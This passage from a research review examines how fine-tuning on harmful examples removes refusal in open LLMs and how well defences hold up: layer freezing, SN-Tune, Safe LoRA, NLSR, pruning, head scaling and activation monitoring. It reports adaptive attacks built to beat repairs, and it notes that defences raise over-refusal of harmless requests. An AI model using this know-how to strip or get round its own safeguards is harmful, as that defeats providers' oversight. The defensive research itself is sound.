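These results suggest freezing every layer up to the recovery depth as a defence. This would also answer the objection about changing inputs, because a frozen block that starts at the first layer receives the same input as before and so produces the same output. Lee and colleagues froze 18 of Llama's 32 layers, and between half and five sixths of the layers in the other models, then repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Afterwards, none of the six models refused more than 4% of requests. In most runs they trained only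 small low-rank additions to the weight matrices (LoRA), but training all of Llama's unfrozen weights gave the same result.

The recovery depth stayed at layer 15 with layers 0 to 5 of Llama frozen, but rose to 27 or 28 with layers 0 to 17 frozen and to 29 or 30 with layers 0 to 23 frozen. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and patching there changes nothing. But that explains a shift only to just above the frozen layers, and with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the recovery depth was about ten layers above them. Copying in the opposite direction gave a matching result. Copying the partly frozen model's state at layer 28 into the intact Llama stopped it from refusing at all, while copying in the state of a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at about 80%.

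In the other five models, the recovery depth settled two to nine layers above the boundary. In two of them it had moved at most three layers, so the long jump is so far a finding about Llama. Freezing failed more generally. Even when the researchers left only the last one or two layers trainable, four of the six models refused at most 13% of requests, while the two OLMo models refused 33% to 96%.

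Lee and colleagues also froze the bands that Li and colleagues published, using the same four models, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmful examples. For comparison, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network. The table shows the range of refusal rates over three runs.

| Model | Published band | Intact | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Other band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
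| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 of 18 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

Only gemma-2b-it visibly benefited from freezing its published band, and even there freezing the comparison band worked better in one of the three runs. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the data, because they understand Li and colleagues to have used only backdoor and ordinary instruction data. That explanation may be incomplete, since Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the SPPFT paper also list a test with harmful data. Differences in how the two groups measured harm may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

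### Fewer refusals, but also fewer unsafe answers

The retest's results depend on how harm is measured. Lee and colleagues had a separate model, Llama Guard, rate every answer as safe or unsafe, and by this measure freezing layers up to the recovery depth reduced the share of unsafe answers in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B the share fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from about 96% to about 90%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no effect on most models, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

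The two measures diverge because the partly frozen models often neither refused nor helped. Answers with no refusal phrase that Llama Guard still rated safe rose from 7% to 30% of all answers. Nearly all of these were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama replied only that this would be illegal and unethical. Under a keyword count, the usual way of calculating ASR, that answer would be recorded as a successful attack. The freeze therefore preserved some safe behaviour that is not counted in the refusal rates, though most answers from five of the six models were still unsafe.

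### Where freezing does work

Freezing also protected refusal when there were few harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues tested purely harmful data and sets of 100 examples, only some of them harmful. They again compared freezing layers 0 to 17 with freezing the last 18.

| Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | 18 other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
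| 5 of 100 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15 of 100 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 35 of 100 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |

With purely harmful data, freezing the layers preserved refusal after 10 examples but not after 25. This limit differs between models. After 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B with its layers frozen still refused at least 95% of requests, while Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B kept only some of their refusals. In the mixed sets, Llama learned the intended task almost as well with the layers frozen as with them unfrozen.

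A company that offers fine-tuning could use the freeze to protect against a few harmful examples accidentally getting into a legitimate dataset. It would not stop someone who can choose how many harmful examples to include. Lee and colleagues describe the safe range as a few percent of the data, but their mixed sets all had 100 examples, so 5% always meant five. The results for purely harmful data suggest that the number of harmful examples matters at least as much as their share. If 5% of a customer's 10,000 examples were harmful, there would be 500 of them, far more than the freeze withstood.

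### Which version survives?

Freezing the top 10% of weights changed nothing, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning undoes refusal by overwriting a few percent of a model's weights. The idea has more support when applied to whole layers and very little data. When Llama was fine-tuned on five harmful examples, freezing its first 18 layers preserved its refusals and freezing a different set of 18 mostly did not, so the damage in that case must depend on changes in the lower part of the network. But 18 layers are more than half the model, so this is hardly a sparse set.

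With more data, the bypass explanation fits the evidence much better. In the frozen Llama, layers 0 to 17 passed on the same information about a request as they had in the intact model, and the later layers turned it into compliance. But fine-tuning may only have changed how the later layers respond to this information, rather than building a separate route. The overwriting and bypass explanations are also compatible, since fine-tuning may change the lower layers when it can and the upper layers when it can't.

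Sparsity then explains less than Wei and colleagues hoped. Refusal seems fragile because many different changes can end it, and that could be true whether it depends on few units or many. To show that sparsity matters, researchers would have to find that models with sparser safety units lose refusal sooner. Zhao and colleagues' results allow a crude comparison of two models. Switching off 0.2% of neurons was enough to destroy refusal in Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 0.4% in Llama2-7B-Chat, yet fine-tuning on mathematics raised ASR by similar amounts, 43 and 41 points respectively. Because the two models started from such different ASRs, the comparison can't settle the question, but it doesn't support the sparsity explanation.

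## Which other defences build on safety units, and how well do they hold up?

Freezing is meant to stop fine-tuning from changing safety units. Other defences strengthen the units beforehand or repair the weights afterwards. Some target jailbreaks and have little to do with fine-tuning.

### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues used their search for safety neurons to build a training method, SN-Tune. It trains only the safety neurons, using about 50 refusals of harmful questions. One pass over the data takes two to four minutes.

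SN-Tune cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly. SN-Tune also worked on base models, which complied with nearly everything before tuning and had an average ASR of 5% to 14% afterwards.

It is less clear how much the choice of neurons matters, because the main experiments don't compare SN-Tune with training random neurons on the same refusals. They compare it with circuit breakers, a rival method that interrupts a model as it starts to produce harmful output. The accuracy tests also wouldn't show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The method is sensitive to the amount of training. The base version of Llama2-7B scored 31.6 on the capability tests in the main experiment,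 but only 6.8 after three passes over the data instead of one, even at a lower learning rate.

The stronger refusals were not much more durable. The group fine-tuned two models on school mathematics, with and without applying SN-Tune first, and measured the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) on plain harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned after SN-Tune | Fine-tuned after RSN-Tune |
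|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |

RSN-Tune, the robust version of SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons that are not also general-purpose foundation neurons. The aim is for later training to adjust mostly the foundation neurons and leave the strengthened refusals alone. RSN-Tune helped much more than SN-Tune, despite the shortage of non-overlapping neurons, and the models learned mathematics about as well as before. But mathematics is an easy test, because it doesn't train a model directly against refusal as harmful examples do. There is no reason to expect the separate neurons to stay unchanged when a model is trained on harmful examples.

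### Projecting the update

A provider can also let fine-tuning run normally and correct the result. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one shows which directions in the weights matter for safety. For each layer, they calculate

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

where the unaligned model is usually the base model. They then project the fine-tuning update ΔW onto the directions in V:

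projected ΔW = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ ΔW

Next, they measure the cosine similarity between the original update and its projection. If it is below a threshold, they replace the update with the projection; otherwise they keep the layer's original update. Suppose an update has two components, alignment changed the weights only along the first, and the threshold is 0.35. An update of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 0.6, so they keep it. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.24, so they replace it with (1, 0).

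In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is not a true projection. It gives more weight to the directions that alignment changed most and rescales the update.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 3% to 96%. Safe LoRA then brought the ASR back to 3% and returned the model's score for general conversation to its original level. But Safe LoRA projected every layer in this test, and discarding the fine-tuning update altogether would also have restored the original scores.

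A mixed dataset is more informative because fine-tuning on it also produces changes worth keeping. The group added the 100 harmful examples to 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation. Safe LoRA projected only seven layers, about 11% of those with an update, and reduced ASR from 45% to 9%. The summarisation score, which fine-tuning had raised from 34% to 51%, fell by less than one point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of layers, and its ASR fell from 21% to 10%. Adding some safe examples to the training data instead reduced that model's ASR slightly further, to 8%.

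### Replacing selected weights

Projecting a whole layer can remove what the model has learned about its new task. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR* (neuron-level safety realignment), therefore replace only some of the weights in a layer. They start by building a reference model that is safer than the original. They take the LoRA weights from before preference learning (W₀) and after it (Wₐ), and extend the change further in the same direction:

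W(reference) = (1 + β) Wₐ − β W₀

With the default β of 0.9, a weight that rose from 0.10 to 0.20 during preference learning becomes 0.29 in the reference model. The defence uses a method close to Wei and colleagues' ActSVD to select the 20% of LoRA weights that matter most for the reference model's safe answers. It then compares these weights in the reference model and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. The layers that differ most are the most likely to receive the reference model's values.

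The group tested this on a Llama-3-8B model that they had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples of which between 1% and 30% were harmful. On average, 61.1% of the model's answers to harmful questions were then unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced this to 53.1% and NLSR to 22.8%, and accuracy on the task stayed around 95%. But on school mathematics, Safe LoRA cut accuracy from 51% to 27%, while NLSR did not reduce it.

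The choice of which weights to replace affected the results. In one comparison, NLSR lowered the share of unsafe answers from 56.6% to 20.4%. Choosing the weights by Wanda or SNIP score lowered it to about 31%, and replacing a random selection lowered it to 46.1%, which is more than a quarter of NLSR's improvement.

The unusually safe, extrapolated reference model also contributes a lot to NLSR's results. On a news classification task, 55.7% of answers were unsafe without repair. NLSR reduced this to 44.4% with the ordinary aligned model as the reference, and to 29.9% with the extrapolated one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding safety that the original model never had, which is useful but is not evidence that fine-tuning had damaged a few critical neurons.

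### Are alignment directions specific to safety?

Safe LoRA works as intended only if the directions that alignment changed have more to do with safety than with learning in general. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference by how much the weights had changed along them.

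They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top alignment directions. This preserved more of the mathematical ability than keeping the same number of random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmful behaviour. Any training seems to change a model's behaviour most effectively along the top directions.

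The reverse experiment gave a matching result. The group fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, while accuracy in mathematics fell faster. The updates from harmful training also overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the alignment updates. If safety had its own region of the weights, one would expect harmful training and alignment to both change that region, since they push refusal in opposite directions.

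This is good evidence against using raw alignment directions as a safety filter, but weaker evidence that nothing in the weights is specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues did not subtract the directions that matter for utility, and removing Wei and colleagues' safety ranks also badly damaged the model until they subtracted those directions. In the three Qwen models, the mixed data raised the harmfulness score by only 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves little room to detect a selective improvement.

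The group also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in largely the same directions. This is compatible with a refusal direction, because two sets of vectors can share most of their main directions and still differ consistently along one.

### Projection compared with shrinking

If alignment directions are not specific to safety, Safe LoRA might work just by making the update smaller. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this by applying a projection like Safe LoRA's to Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they shrank each update to the same size without changing its direction. They used two ordinary fine-tuning set-ups and two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get round it. Without repair, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rates after repair.

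| Fine-tuning | Projection | Shrinking only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention matrices only, 3 epochs | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Ordinary, all seven matrices per layer, 5 epochs | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Adaptive attack A | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Adaptive attack B | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |

Projection did clearly better than shrinking against ordinary fine-tuning, so the alignment directions carry some useful information. Against the adaptive attacks it did no better than shrinking, though both methods restored refusal. Those attacks were designed to beat a different repair, and the experiment includes none aimed at projection. Hsu and colleagues concede that such an attack might succeed, because the method is public.

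The projection in these tests was also very strong, applying to every matrix and leaving only 8% to 17% of the update's size. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, which spares some matrices, the models still refused at most 4% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger projection worked, but it might also undo a customer's legitimate training. These runs used only harmful data, so they don't measure how much would be lost.

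The repair that the adaptive attacks targeted is simpler and doesn't need a base model. It splits the update into its singular directions and deletes the two largest. After short fine-tuning of the attention matrices alone, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because random directions contain less of the update.

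On Llama-3.1-8B, the result depended heavily on how the fine-tuning was done. Repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the standard set-up, 74% when the fine-tuning covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% when it also ran for eight epochs instead of three. Customers might make both changes for ordinary reasons, without trying to evade the repair. One of the adaptive attacks reduced the recovery to zero.

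Lee and colleagues also tried to predict when the repair would fail by comparing the shape of an update with those of 75 harmless updates, but their detector flagged only 3 of 14 failures. It is also uncertain how much of the model's improvement survives a successful repair. On mixed datasets, the mildest deletion that restored refusal kept 98% of the improvement in the probability of the correct answers, but only 28% of the improvement in a measure of how closely the model's own answers matched them.

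### Pruning

Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights least relevant to safety made Llama-2-7B-chat slightly harder to attack. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, report a similar effect from ordinary Wanda pruning, which removes the lowest-scoring weights without scoring safety separately. They pruned the attention layers of three 7B chat models and tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts.

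Llama-2-chat refused more often as pruning removed up to 20% of its attention weights, with an average gain of 8.5%. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral, which was the least safe to begin with, hardly changed. Pruning may therefore strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but it doesn't seem to create one.

Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by a jailbreak's cover story. Pruning could also make the model worse at following long role-play instructions. They counted incomplete or incorrect answers as successful attacks, so gibberish did not count as safe, and most benchmark scores changed little. But accuracy on school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at the best pruning level, and none of the benchmarks measures role-play directly.

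The evidence on automated attacks is much more limited, because the group tried adversarial suffixes on only ten requests. The attack succeeded on four of them against the unpruned model, none at 30% pruning, and four again at 40%. The result at 30% could easily be chance, since it was the only good one among four pruning levels, and resistance to the hand-written jailbreaks had got worse at that level.

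### Strengthening heads and neurons

Chu and colleagues edited models without training them, by strengthening the detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons they had identified. They doubled the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head and, in some models, multiplied those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then generated new adversarial suffixes against each edited model, which is a fairer test than reusing suffixes made for the original. The average share of safe answers across six models rose from 43% to about 70%, while accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about two points.

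Results varied widely between models. Llama-3 reached a safety rate of 98%, but Guanaco, a weakly aligned model, only rose from 10% to 18%. Against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, Qwen3 improved from 48% to 94% and Mistral from 2% to 34%. Larger edits could also destroy the safe behaviour. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the selected heads in Llama-3 by four instead of two, without changing the neurons, its safety rate under the suffix attack was 8%.

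Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate rose from 32% to 48% in Mistral and from 39% to 45% in Llama-3, though it fell from 69% to 64% in Llama-2. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model, it refused 98% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original, but also 66% of plainly harmless ones. A defence's ASR therefore means little without a test on harmless requests, which many of these studies omit from their main results.

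### Monitoring

Chen and colleagues used the activations of the safety neurons they had identified to predict whether the model's next answer would be harmful, without changing the model. Their classifier had an average accuracy of 79.4% on benchmarks other than the one it was trained on. That is too inaccurate to block answers automatically, but a provider could use the classifier to decide which answers should get a slower, more careful check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers would be harmful, and the classifier is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones. It would flag about 79 harmful answers and about 2,040 harmless ones.

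### Who could use these defences?

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers has the most options, because the customer never handles the weights. The provider can strengthen the safety neurons beforehand, keep the original model for comparison, repair the update, and test the result on harmful and harmless requests before releasing it. NLSR has the best published results for mixed data, although it still left about a fifth of answers unsafe. Someone who downloads another person's fine-tuned model can also use the repairs if the original is available.

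None of these defences could stop someone who has the weights and wants a model that complies. That person can skip the repair and the monitoring. SN-Tune, RSN-Tune, pruning and weight scaling are built into the weights, but further training can change the weights again. Zhao and colleagues tested SN-Tune and RSN-Tune against later fine-tuning, but only on harmless mathematics, and even that weakened refusal. Chu and colleagues list the effect of further fine-tuning on their edited models as an open question.

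A defence against someone who holds the weights would need to make the model's refusals survive deliberate retraining. Some researchers are trying to achieve this by changing the alignment stage. One such method, TAR, is designed to withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but it does not rely on finding a small set of safety units to protect.
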